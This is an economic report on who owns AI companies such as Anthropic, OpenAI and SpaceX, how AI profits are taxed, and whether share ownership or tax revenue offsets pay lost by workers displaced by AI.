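Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion in the private sale. At the offer price, their combined stakes were worth $308 billion, a paper gain of roughly $260 billion. Amazon's accounts for the first nine months of 2026 include $62.9 billion of gains on private investments, mostly from Anthropic. These paper gains are not counted as AI profits in the household test.

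Amazon's stake in Anthropic would grow to 23.6% if it converted all its notes, but it may convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%. A contract also caps Google's stake, according to Fortune (2026).

Amazon and Google also profit from Anthropic as suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, in addition to its $121.3 billion commitment to Google. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, where they keep a fee. Amazon can therefore make money from Anthropic even in years when Anthropic makes no profit. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose a very large customer along with its investment.

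Some of the suppliers' money will come back to them. Zinner reported that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months after September 2026, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Google's $10 billion purchase reduced the financing it had already agreed to provide by the same amount, so the sale brought the cash forward without adding to the total.

Amazon's and Google's shareholders indirectly own the two companies' combined 28% of Anthropic. If those shareholders resemble the owners of listed American stock in general, foreigners hold roughly 9 points of the 28, Americans' retirement accounts and pensions hold 9.5, Americans' taxable accounts hold 8, and nonprofits, governments and insurers hold the rest. Jeff Bezos's 8.9% of Amazon gives him about 1.3% of Anthropic, worth $14 billion at the offer price. That is about 70% of what each co-founder has.

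American retirement savings include a larger stake in Anthropic, through Amazon and Google stock, than investors bought in the whole public offering. A saver with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund owns roughly $45 of Anthropic this way.

Retirement accounts hold about $105 billion of the total. If the poorer half of households owned 5% of that, the same share they own of workplace retirement accounts, they would have only about $77 per household.

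### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and reorganised on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the new company, and Microsoft had about 27%. Other investors and employees owned the remaining 47%, according to *OpenAIが非営利法人の支配下にある営利企業への組織再編を完了した* in 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese record of events in the technology industry.

Those percentages are still widely used, but they are probably too high now. The Japanese investment company SoftBank put another $30 billion into OpenAI in three instalments between April and October 2026. It has now invested $64.6 billion and owns about 13%, according to 新浪网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese report on SoftBank's results. When a company issues new shares, existing shareholders who don't buy any own a smaller fraction of the company. If the new shares make up a tenth of the enlarged company,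 a 26% stake becomes 23.4%.

If the foundation and Microsoft own at most their 2025 percentages of OpenAI and SoftBank owns 13%, employees and other investors own at least 34%. Microsoft's stake, like Amazon's stake in Anthropic, belongs mostly to savers and funds around the world. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, owns about a third of SoftBank, so he indirectly owns roughly 4% of OpenAI.

*Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that only the foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so a charity with about a quarter of the shares controls the company. Microsoft has a similar claim on profits but cannot appoint directors.

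At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The $167 billion total made it the largest American charity by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it had. Over the following months it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). Its assets are almost entirely OpenAI stock, so to give much more, it would have to sell shares or wait for dividends.

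OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, but said a listing "may be a while". Parekh wrote that by late October the expected listing date was 2027. Until OpenAI lists, most people can own part of it only through shareholders such as Microsoft and SoftBank.

### SpaceX

SpaceX sold shares at $135 each and had about 13.1 billion shares after the listing, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Public investors bought just under 5% of the company, including the extra shares the banks took up.

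Musk owns a far larger share of SpaceX than any founder owns of Anthropic. Press estimates from before the listing gave him a little over 40% of the shares and close to 80% of the votes. A 40% stake would have been worth about $700 billion at the offer price, five times what Anthropic's seven co-founders have between them.

Most of SpaceX's revenue has come from rocket launches and satellite internet, not AI. It lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.7 billion. Its largest AI income may now come from a competitor, Anthropic, which agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) until May 2029 to use its data centres. Either company can end the contract at 90 days' notice. Musk therefore gains when Anthropic's customers use more computing, even if xAI's own model falls behind.

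### Who could buy before the listings

American law lets a private company raise money without a prospectus if it sells to accredited investors, who are mostly institutions and wealthy people. An individual generally qualifies with a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home, or an income above $200,000. The SEC estimated in 2023 that a little under a fifth of households qualified. Few of those households could have bought shares directly from Anthropic, which raised billions of dollars at a time from investors it chose.

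Venture capital firms led most of the funding rounds. They invest money from pension funds, university endowments, foundations and rich families, usually for a yearly fee and a fifth of the profit. If a venture fund turns $100 million from a teachers' pension plan into $1 billion, the firm keeps about $180 million of the gain and the plan gets the rest. As at CalPERS, the plan's gain doesn't raise anyone's pension.

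State funds could also invest in the labs. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. Through GIC, Singapore's residents had a collective stake in Anthropic nine months before ordinary Americans could buy shares.

Early investors paid much less than the public. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the March 2025 round, which valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. The value at listing was about 24 times as high, but part of that increase is money that later investors paid in. To estimate the rise in the price of one share, divide the company's value just before each round by its value just after the previous one, then multiply the results:

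(170 ÷ 61.5) × (350 ÷ 183) × (900 ÷ 380) × (83 ÷ 58.90) ≈ 17.6

The first three terms use company values in billions of dollars from AllMind's list of rounds. The last compares the $83 offer price with the $58.90 that investors paid in spring 2026, adjusted for a later ten-for-one share split (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). The true rise was somewhat smaller, because Anthropic also gave new shares to employees between rounds. An investor who put in $10,000 in March 2025 had at most about $176,000 at the offer price. An investor who bought in spring 2026 had gained 41% in about six months.

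Members of the public could ask for shares at $83, but Anthropic did not guarantee that anyone would get them, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Those who missed out had to buy on the market, where the shares opened at $111.50. Two trading days later the shares closed at $87.64, 21% below the opening price.

The case for keeping small savers out of private companies is strongest when they would be choosing single companies. Most start-ups fail, private firms disclose little, and a worker who picked one AI company in 2021 could easily have picked a bad one. A venture fund can survive failures by spreading its money over dozens of companies. The argument applies less well to a pension account that holds a small slice of many private firms. Such an account could have captured some of the growth at much less risk.

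Savers could invest in Anthropic indirectly by buying shares in Amazon or Alphabet, which owned stakes in it. These shares were a weak substitute, because even in late 2026 Anthropic made up only a small part of either company's value.

### Promises to give shares away

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic announced a new charitable fund and said that about 20% of its shares would go to the public good, counting founders' pledges and employees' donations. That is an unusually large share, but some of these commitments are much more binding than others.

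The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion in total at the offer price. The prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders don't have to name a recipient or a date, and they can legally change their minds. Most of their shares are also under a lockup, which bans selling for up to a year after the listing.

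Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. He can't take these shares back, but he still votes them. They amount to about 2% of the shares the filing lists under his name. Donor-advised funds have no yearly payout requirement, so the money may take years to reach a working charity.

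About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a donation scheme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and the company's matching shares would come to about $53 billion. Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost of the matching shares.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company by the larger share count, worth $74 billion at $87.64 each. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, and for now Anthropic's board decides what it pays out. The shares "may be transferred or donated to a third party, or otherwise sold", according to the filing quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Until the board makes a payment, Anthropic in effect still holds the shares.

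The board may, but does not have to, add shares equal to up to 2% of the company each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price. The first milestone is $124.50, and the price has to be above it on at least 90 of 120 trading days.

Of all these promises, the fund comes closest to addressing the needs of displaced workers. Anthropic mentioned job losses from AI as one problem the fund might address, and "direct distributions to specific populations" as one method. It hasn't said who would qualify or when payments would start. Spending 5% of the fund's value each year would provide about $3.7 billion, enough to replace a year of median full-time pay for about 57,000 people. That assumes the share price holds up and the board spends all of the money on displaced workers.

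## Who pays the taxes on AI profits, and how much returns to the public?

A displaced worker who owns no shares can still benefit from AI profits, because governments tax those profits and spend the money on schools, health care and unemployment benefits. The Tax Foundation's *Business Taxes* explains that the United States taxes profits at two levels, the company and the shareholder.

### What the company pays

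The federal corporate income tax is 21%, so a company with $100 of taxable profit owes $21. State taxes add a few dollars in some places. But taxable profit can be much smaller than the profit in a company's accounts.

Nvidia pays fairly close to the full rate. In the year to January 2026 it earned $123 billion before tax in the United States and reported $19 billion of federal tax, or $15.50 for every $100, according to *Nvidia's Tax Bill Shows It's Not Just Zero-Tax Corporations* (Gardner, 2026). Matthew Gardner works at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning research group that compiles such figures from company filings. Nvidia's largest tax saving, $4.2 billion, came from a deduction for income earned from foreign customers.

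Microsoft currently pays much less than the 21% federal corporate tax rate. Microsoft (2026) reported US profit of $103.6 billion for the year to June 2026 and federal tax of $2.5 billion. A year earlier, it owed $14.1 billion on $69.2 billion. *Microsoft Reports a 2.44 Percent Federal Tax Rate* (Gardner, 2026) attributes two-thirds of the gap between the two rates to write-offs for equipment.

The 2025 tax law lets a company deduct the full cost of servers in the year it buys them, instead of over several years as before. A $100 million purchase therefore cuts that year's tax by $21 million. The law also restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States.

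| Company | US profit ($bn) | Federal tax per $100 of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 123 | $15.50 |
| Alphabet | 144 | $7.90 |
| Meta | 79 | $3.60 |
| Microsoft | 101 | $2.40 |
| Amazon | 89 | $1.40 |

*Figures are for 2025, except Nvidia's (year to January 2026) and Microsoft's (year to June 2026). ITEP subtracts state tax from Microsoft's profit.*

The figures for the other three companies come from ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance*, which also found that 706 profitable corporations paid an average tax rate of 10.4%, the lowest in more than 40 years of ITEP's studies. The rates at Amazon and Alphabet look a little lower than they should because both companies count paper gains on their Anthropic shares as profit but owe no tax on those gains until they sell the shares.

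More importantly, an early deduction mostly postpones tax. A company that has written off its servers in the first year has nothing left to deduct for them in the second. Microsoft recorded another $12.8 billion of federal tax that it expects to pay later, which brings its total to about $15 per $100, much like Nvidia's. The delay is still valuable. At an interest rate of 8%, getting the $21 million immediately instead of in five equal yearly parts is worth about $2.9 million. While a company keeps buying more equipment each year, the new deductions also offset the postponed tax as it falls due, which delays payment further.

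A minimum tax is supposed to limit this. Since 2023, companies with average profits above $1 billion have owed at least 15% of the profit in their accounts. But Congress let them subtract the faster equipment write-offs from that profit too, and ITEP (2026) argues that Treasury notices have weakened the tax further.

Because of the write-offs, a chip sale can also reduce federal revenue at first. When Nvidia sells $100 million of equipment to a cloud company, it makes about $67 million of profit and owes roughly $10 million in tax. The cloud company saves $21 million in tax if it has other profits to deduct the cost from. The government then collects about $11 million less that year, not counting tax on Nvidia's suppliers and staff, and recovers the money only if the equipment earns a profit.

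Some of the tax goes to governments outside the US. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft paid $6.5 billion of income tax in cash to Ireland and $6.2 billion to the US federal government. Gardner reported that in 2025 Microsoft booked 38% of its worldwide income in Ireland, where it had 3% of its employees.

### What the owners pay

After Nvidia pays $15.50 of the $100 in federal tax, the remaining $84.50 belongs to shareholders. In the three months to July 2026, the company paid about 10% of its after-tax profit as dividends, spent 33% on buybacks and kept 57% (Nvidia, 2026). At those proportions, shareholders receive $8.50 in dividends. The company keeps the other $76 or spends it on buybacks, which should raise the share price. In May, Nvidia raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent a share to 25 cents.

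An American with shares in a taxable brokerage account pays 15% on most dividends and on gains from selling shares held for over a year. People with low incomes pay nothing, and the richest pay 23.8%, which combines a 20% rate with a 3.8% tax on investment income. The top rate on ordinary income is 37%.

A retirement account pays no tax on dividends or gains. Savers usually do pay income tax when they take money out, but that tax replaces the one they did not pay when they put the money in. Suppose a worker in the 22% bracket saves $1,000 of her pay and it doubles. She withdraws $2,000, pays $440 and keeps $1,560. If she had paid the 22% at the start and owed nothing afterwards, she would have invested $780 and also ended with $1,560. In effect, she pays tax on her wages but not on the investment gain.

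Foreign investors generally owe no U.S. tax on gains from selling shares. They owe 30% on dividends, a rate that tax treaties commonly cut to 15%, and foreign governments' funds are usually exempt.

| Owner of the $100 of Nvidia profit | US tax if the owner keeps the shares | US tax if the owner sells and collects the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement account | $15.50 | $15.50 |
| Foreigner with a 15% treaty rate | $16.80 | $16.80 |
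| American taxable account, 15% rate | $16.80 | $28.20 |
| American taxable account, top rate | $17.50 | $35.60 |

*Includes Nvidia's own federal tax. Assumes that the $76 adds $76 to the value of the owner's shares.*

At the full corporate rate, a top-bracket owner who received all the profit at once would lose $39.80 of every $100 to federal tax, the figure critics of double taxation usually have in mind. Few owners are in that position, because only 28% of listed American stock is in taxable accounts. If no shareholders sold their stock, federal tax on $100 of Nvidia profit would average about $16.50.

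Nvidia's $19 billion in tax works out to roughly $55 for each American and goes into the general budget. The Congressional Budget Office puts all federal corporate tax collections at $452 billion a year, none of which is reserved for people who lose work to AI.

### Gains that may never meet a tax

American households gained $10.7 trillion on their stock in the second quarter of 2026. Almost none of that was taxable income, because owners owe tax on a gain only when they sell. An owner who never needs to sell can avoid the tax for life.

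Jensen Huang owns 3.3% of Nvidia, so his share of its profit is about $8.7 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate. His dividends come to about $810 million, on which he would owe roughly $190 million in federal tax. If he sold no shares, his personal tax would be about 2% of his share of the profit, on top of the tax Nvidia had already paid. Rich owners can also get cash without owing income tax by borrowing against their shares, because loans don't count as income.

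Capital gains tax can disappear when the owner of the shares dies. If a founder's shares cost her almost nothing and are now worth $1 billion, she owes about $238 million if she sells them. If she dies still holding them, the tax authorities treat her heirs as having bought the shares at that day's price, so they could sell immediately and owe no tax on her gain. A separate estate tax takes 40% of what she leaves above $15 million, but trusts often reduce it. Shares given to charity avoid both taxes, and the donor usually also gets a deduction. This would apply to the shares that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away, if they do so.

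There are reasons to tax a gain only when the owner sells. Private companies are hard to value, and if the tax were due earlier, an owner might have to sell part of a business to pay it and the government would have to give money back after a crash. A high share price also reflects profits that the company has yet to earn, on which it will owe corporate tax later. None of these reasons justifies erasing the gain for tax purposes when the owner dies.

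### Who ends up poorer because of the corporate tax?

Nvidia sends the payment, but the money ultimately comes from its owners, from workers who earn less, or from customers who pay more. Economists call the way this burden is divided tax incidence, and it affects how much of the $15.50 comes from AI's owners.

A corporate tax can lower workers' pay because investors can put their money elsewhere. Suppose they can get 8% a year after tax in other investments. An American factory that earns 10% before a 21% tax would leave them with 7.9%, so they build it abroad. American workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less. The more easily capital moves, the more of the tax falls on people who don't move.

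By contrast, a tax on economic rent, the profit above what investors need, falls on a company's owners. Suppose Nvidia would make $60 billion of profit at one chip price and $55 billion at a higher price, with fewer sales. After a 21% tax, it would keep $47.4 billion or $43.5 billion. The lower price still earns more, so Nvidia makes the same number of chips and employs the same people, and its owners bear the whole tax.

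Toder (2025), a review of the research, treats the tax on normal returns separately from the tax on rent. The Tax Policy Center's model, described by Gale and Thorpe (2024), does the same. The model counts 40% of corporate profit as normal returns and splits the tax on those evenly between workers and owners of capital. It assigns the tax on the other 60% to shareholders, so workers bear 20% of the corporate tax.

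The official estimates are close to this. The CBO and Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation put 75% of the corporate tax burden on owners and 25% on workers, and the Treasury puts 82% on owners, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group that thinks these figures understate the workers' share. The left-leaning Economic Policy Institute disagrees in *New Research Yields Old Results*, saying that some analysts in the 2000s blamed the tax for wage losses of up to four times the revenue it raised, and that later studies undermined much of that work.

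Two well-known studies found a larger burden on workers than the official estimates do. *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?* (2016), by Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Owen Zidar, compared American areas whose states had changed their business taxes by different amounts. It found that workers received 30% to 35% of the gain from a cut, landowners 25% to 30% and firm owners about 40%. *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* (2018), by Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch, used 6,800 changes in German towns' business taxes. It found that workers bore about half of the burden, and that young, low-skilled and female employees bore more than others.

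The results of both studies may not carry over to a national tax on American companies. Both concern local taxes, and a firm can leave a town or a state far more easily than it can leave the United States. German workers also often bargain collectively over pay, so they can share in profits and therefore in taxes on profits, while few private-sector workers in the United States belong to unions.

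The 2017 tax cut provides closer evidence. It lowered the top rate for ordinary corporations from 35% to 21%, but gave a smaller cut to the owners of S corporations, who pay personal tax on their firms' profits. Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers' Earnings*, compared the two types using federal tax records for 49,235 firms. The groups had followed similar paths before the law. Afterwards, the firms with the larger cut invested and hired more, but earnings did not rise for the lower-paid 90% of their workers.

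Owners received 60% of the gains, executives 8%, other highly paid workers 32% and low-paid workers nothing. Many of the people who gained were both employees and shareholders. After accounting for this overlap, the study found that 87% of the gains went to the top tenth of earners. So even where workers bear part of the corporate tax, they may not be the workers AI is likely to displace.

| Estimate | Part of the burden or gain that falls to workers |
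|---|---|
| Treasury | 18% |
| Tax Policy Center | 20% |
| CBO and Joint Committee on Taxation | 25% |
| Suárez Serrato and Zidar, US states | 30–35% |
| Kennedy and colleagues, 2017 tax cut | 40%, none of it to low-paid workers |
| Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch, German towns | about 50% |

Kennedy and colleagues measured only the first two years, and lower taxes could take longer to raise wages, as companies build up equipment. The Tax Foundation objects to the official estimates on similar grounds, arguing that taxed businesses may invest and hire less. Kennedy and colleagues also left out listed companies and those with sales above $10 billion, which excludes Nvidia, Microsoft and every other large AI company.

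For those companies, theory suggests that the tax falls mainly on owners. Most of Nvidia's profit is probably rent, so taxing it should have little effect on wages in general. If workers bore 25% of the $15.50, they would bear $3.90, but at Nvidia the amount is probably less. When firms share rent with their staff, a case Gale and Thorpe studied, the staff also bear some of the tax. At an AI company, much of that portion would fall on engineers with stock awards.

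Immediate write-offs shift the tax further towards rent. If a company buys $100 of servers and deducts the cost at once, it saves $21 in tax and spends only $79 of its own money. If the servers bring in $110 a year later, it pays $23.10 in tax and keeps $86.90, which is 10% more than $79, so the tax hasn't reduced its 10% return. If the servers bring in $150, the government collects $31.50, which is $8.40 more than its $21 would have grown to at 10%. That $8.40 is 21% of the $40 of rent. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, note that a tax of this kind isolates rent in theory, provided that companies can't also deduct interest. American companies can deduct a lot of interest, so a debt-funded data centre may get a subsidy instead.

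The case for write-offs is therefore stronger than Microsoft's 2.4% tax rate suggests. They encourage investment, and the government still taxes unusually high profits if the company earns them and reports them in the United States.

### The same $100 as wages

The federal government immediately collects about $22 of every $100 a company spends on employing a single person at the median full-time wage. That wage is $1,251 a week, or about $65,000 a year. The employer pays another 7.65% for Social Security and Medicare, the health programme for older people, which brings its total cost to about $70,000. The worker also pays 7.65%, plus about $5,600 in federal income tax, so the taxes add up to about $15,600. For a software engineer on $150,000, the government collects about $30 of every $100.

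| Where the $100 goes | Federal tax in the same year |
|---|---|
| Pay of a software engineer on $150,000 | $30 |
| Pay of a median full-time worker | $22 |
| Nvidia profit, if shareholders don't sell | $16.50 |
| Microsoft profit, company tax only | $2.40 |

About $14 of the median worker's $22 goes to Social Security and Medicare, to which company profits contribute almost nothing. She builds up a right to benefits as she pays, so this part isn't purely a tax. But her payments support people who have already retired, and they stop when her job ends.

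If AI moved $100 a year from a median worker's pay to Nvidia's profit, the federal government would lose nearly $6 a year in tax. It might also have to pay the worker unemployment benefits. Nvidia's profit would need to rise by about $135 for every $100 of lost pay to bring in the same tax. Moving $1 trillion a year from median workers' pay to profits would cost the government almost $60 billion a year at Nvidia's tax rate and about $110 billion at the 10.4% average rate that ITEP found.

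### What happens to public revenue if the labour share falls?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that governments should not redesign taxes around the risk that a falling labour share will reduce revenue. ITIF (2026) expects most displaced workers to find other jobs, as in earlier waves of new technology. In its simple model, the labour share would have to fall surprisingly far before total tax revenue fell, because of economic growth.

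Suppose pay is half of national income and is taxed at 22%, while all other income is taxed at 16.5%, as Nvidia's profit is. If AI makes the economy 12% bigger, pay's share of income could fall from 50% to about 12.5% before tax revenue fell below its original level. If other income were taxed at only 3.4%, roughly Microsoft's current rate plus one percentage point for tax on dividends, pay's share could fall only to about 43%. These are crude estimates, since much non-wage income is rent on homes or the profit of small businesses. But they suggest that revenue depends at least as much on how heavily governments tax profits as on how many jobs AI takes.

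Collecting as much money as before may not be enough, because public services also get more expensive as an economy grows. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled this for the European Union, where taxes on work are higher than taxes on capital. The first part of the effect is simple:

rise in deficit = (tax rate on labour − tax rate on capital) × fall in labour share

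If labour income were taxed at 40% and capital income at 25%, a five-point fall in the labour share would raise the deficit by 0.75% of economic output. The second part comes from public services such as schools and hospitals, which employ many people and are harder to automate. In the model, automation raises wages, so these services cost more relative to other things, and households want more of them as they get richer.

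In the main scenario, automation makes output 12% larger and the deficit rises by nearly 1% of output. Almost all of that rise comes from the lower tax on capital. If governments kept services as they are, the deficit would fall by 1.5% of output. Services could grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. The result therefore depends on voters' demands as well as technology. The model leaves out any rise in unemployment and holds benefit payments steady as a share of the economy, so it may be too optimistic about a period of heavy job losses.

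In the model, foreign ownership makes the deficit worse. When foreigners supply the extra capital, their income isn't subject to the local consumption tax, and perhaps not to the capital tax either, so the deficit rises even if services don't grow. A European country that buys its AI from American companies is in a similar position. The United States is better placed because the companies pay federal tax before any profit goes to foreign shareholders.

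Korinek and Lockwood consider a more extreme future in which machines can do nearly all work. If pay fell to 5% of national income, even a 100% tax on it would raise only that 5%. They would then rely mainly on consumption taxes, such as a sales tax, which reach owners when they spend. With a 25% sales tax, $100 of savings buys only $80 of goods whenever the owner spends it, so the tax takes a fifth of existing wealth without discouraging new investment. But a founder who holds $20 billion of shares and spends $20 million a year would pay very little tax relative to that wealth for decades.

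They would also tax rent more heavily, since that doesn't discourage investment. Taxing all capital income more is harder. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that capital taxes should matter more as the labour share falls, but that they may require countries to cooperate because capital moves easily. Companies can also shift rent abroad on paper, so if one country alone raised its tax on AI profits, companies might report more of those profits in a country such as Ireland.

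## Do the gains reach the workers who lose pay to AI?

Taxes return part of AI's profits to the public, but the government sets none of that money aside for people who lose work to AI, so any direct compensation has to come from owning shares. A household comes out ahead if N = s × P − W is positive, where s is its share of AI-company ownership, P is AI profits after tax, and W is the pay it lost.

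### A trillion dollars of profit

Suppose AI adds $1 trillion a year to after-tax corporate profits, nearly four times Nvidia's annual profit at its latest quarterly rate. Suppose also that American households receive all of it in proportion to the stock they own. By comparison, an equal split would give each household about $7,300.

The bottom half of households owns 0.6% of stock, according to the Federal Reserve's quarterly accounts, so it would get about $6 billion, or $85 per household. The older, often-repeated figure of 1% would make that about $150 per household. Each household in the top 1% would get about $372,000.

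This version overstates American households' gains because foreigners own about a third of listed American stock. It also understates ordinary savers' share because the quarterly accounts leave out 401(k)s. The last column of the table corrects for both. Following Rosenthal and Mucciolo's split of listed stock, it assigns 38% of the profit to foreigners, nonprofits and governments, 34% to Americans' retirement savings and 28% to their taxable accounts. It then divides the retirement money among households in proportion to 401(k) balances, and the taxable money in proportion to the stock in the quarterly accounts.

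| Households, ranked by wealth | Yearly gain if Americans get the whole $1 trillion | Yearly gain after both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $372,000 | $133,000 |
| Next 9% | $30,000 | $20,500 |
| Next 40% | $2,100 | $3,000 |
| Bottom half | $85 | $280 |

The $280 is still too high, because it includes investment gains that traditional pension plans don't pass on to their members. It is also an average, and most of these households own little or no stock. Even $280 is less than a quarter of the value that users in the Collis and Brynjolfsson experiments put on a year of generative AI, so the poorer half of households probably gains more from AI as customers than as owners.

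A household in the "next 9%" group in which one person loses $20,000 of pay would roughly break even if AI profits were $1 trillion a year. For an average household in the next 40% to break even after the same loss, AI profits would have to be nearly $7 trillion a year. For one in the bottom half, they would have to be about $71 trillion, more than twice the output of the American economy. The claim that the stock market compensates workers therefore holds reasonably well for people near the top of the wealth distribution but fails for nearly everyone else.

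A trillion dollars of profit would be enough to cover the lost pay. If five million workers each lost $20,000, their losses would total $100 billion, a tenth of that profit.

### How much stock would replace $20,000 of pay?

American households held $74 trillion of stock in mid-2026, counting funds and workplace retirement accounts, according to *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026). If they received the whole trillion in profit, they would earn an extra $1.35 a year for every $100 of stock. A worker would therefore need about $1.5 million of stock to replace $20,000 a year in lost pay, or $2.4 million if only 62% of the profit reached households.

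| Saver or family | Savings | Share of the $1 trillion | Part of a $20,000 loss it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, median 401(k) at Vanguard | $1,900 | $26 | 0.1% |
| Lower half by income, median among stock owners | $12,600 | $170 | 0.9% |
| Aged 45–54, median among families with retirement savings | $115,000 | $1,600 | 8% |
| Top tenth by income, median among stock owners | $608,000 | $8,200 | 41% |

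*Assumes that all the savings are in stock. Vanguard's figure is for the end of 2024 and the others are for 2022.*

Share prices have risen a great deal since 2022. Even if every balance in the table had doubled, none would cover the loss.

A worker who owned only AI companies would need to invest less. At the end of November 2026, 1,870 Nvidia shares cost about $290,000, and at the company's latest quarterly profit rate they would give her a claim on $20,000 of profit a year. She would receive only about $1,870 of that in dividends, though, and would depend on a single company whose shares had recently lost almost half their value in six weeks.

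She could also sell shares after a price rise. If investors expected the extra trillion every year and required a 5% return, the value of companies would rise by $20 trillion at once. If American households received all of that gain, their stock would be worth 27% more. A 50-year-old with $115,000 in stock would gain about $31,000, enough to replace a year and a half of lost pay. But if she had expected to earn the $20,000 every year until she retired at 65, that pay would be worth about $208,000 today at the same 5% rate. Her gain would replace 15% of that, before tax.

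### Who is losing work

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed one set of these firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted these into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

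Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the three least exposed groups. If both started at 100, the most exposed groups ended at 89 and the least exposed at 110, a gap of 19%. By the same calculation, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and they did not cut base pay in exposed jobs. The declines were concentrated in work where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people use it to help with their own work, especially for experienced staff. In the household test, W is therefore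 mostly whole salaries that young people never start to earn.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies jobs and skills, found a similar slowdown in hiring in its November 2026 report *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Its co-author was RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The report compares white-collar employment with its growth path from 2005 to 2019. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than that path implies, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

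In industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the wider economy. But the figure of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the assumption that growth would have continued at its earlier pace. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes of the decline.

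Brynjolfsson and colleagues found exposed jobs growing in payroll data, while Burning Glass found white-collar jobs shrinking. One reason may be that the payroll study included only firms that stayed in the data throughout. Such firms tend to grow faster than the economy, so the study is better for comparing groups of workers than for counting total jobs.

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warning signs, not as proof that AI caused the decline. Exposed jobs had already diverged somewhat from other jobs before ChatGPT, mainly around the pandemic, but by November 2022 they were back to about their pre-pandemic position relative to the rest. The gap that has opened since then shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But it has kept widening long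 after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) makes a stronger case for doubt by looking at earlier downturns. Meng and Chen measured how employment of 22- to 24-year-olds changed in exposed industries compared with other industries, then subtracted the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44. By this measure, young workers' employment had fallen behind by about 16% by late 2025. The same method gives about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and 18% for 2008–09, both before employers had generative AI.

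Young workers in these industries therefore seem to lose ground when firms cut back for any reason. But in earlier episodes exposed industries also lost older workers, and this time they have not. The recent gap is also larger than is typical of periods without a downturn. The result is less stable in survey data on occupations, where a gap of about 12% shrinks to 2% if small and large groups of workers get equal weight.

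Other studies find little effect from AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard concluded that adopting AI was not the main reason for falling early-career employment in Denmark, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). The same review describes an earlier paper by Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study. That paper found no systematic difference in American survey data between occupations more and less exposed to AI.

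There is fairly strong evidence that young Americans are having a harder time getting into jobs exposed to AI, but it is still uncertain how much of this AI has caused. If the cause is mostly interest rates, it matters less today who owns the companies that profit from AI, but it would matter a great deal if AI later replaced workers on a larger scale.

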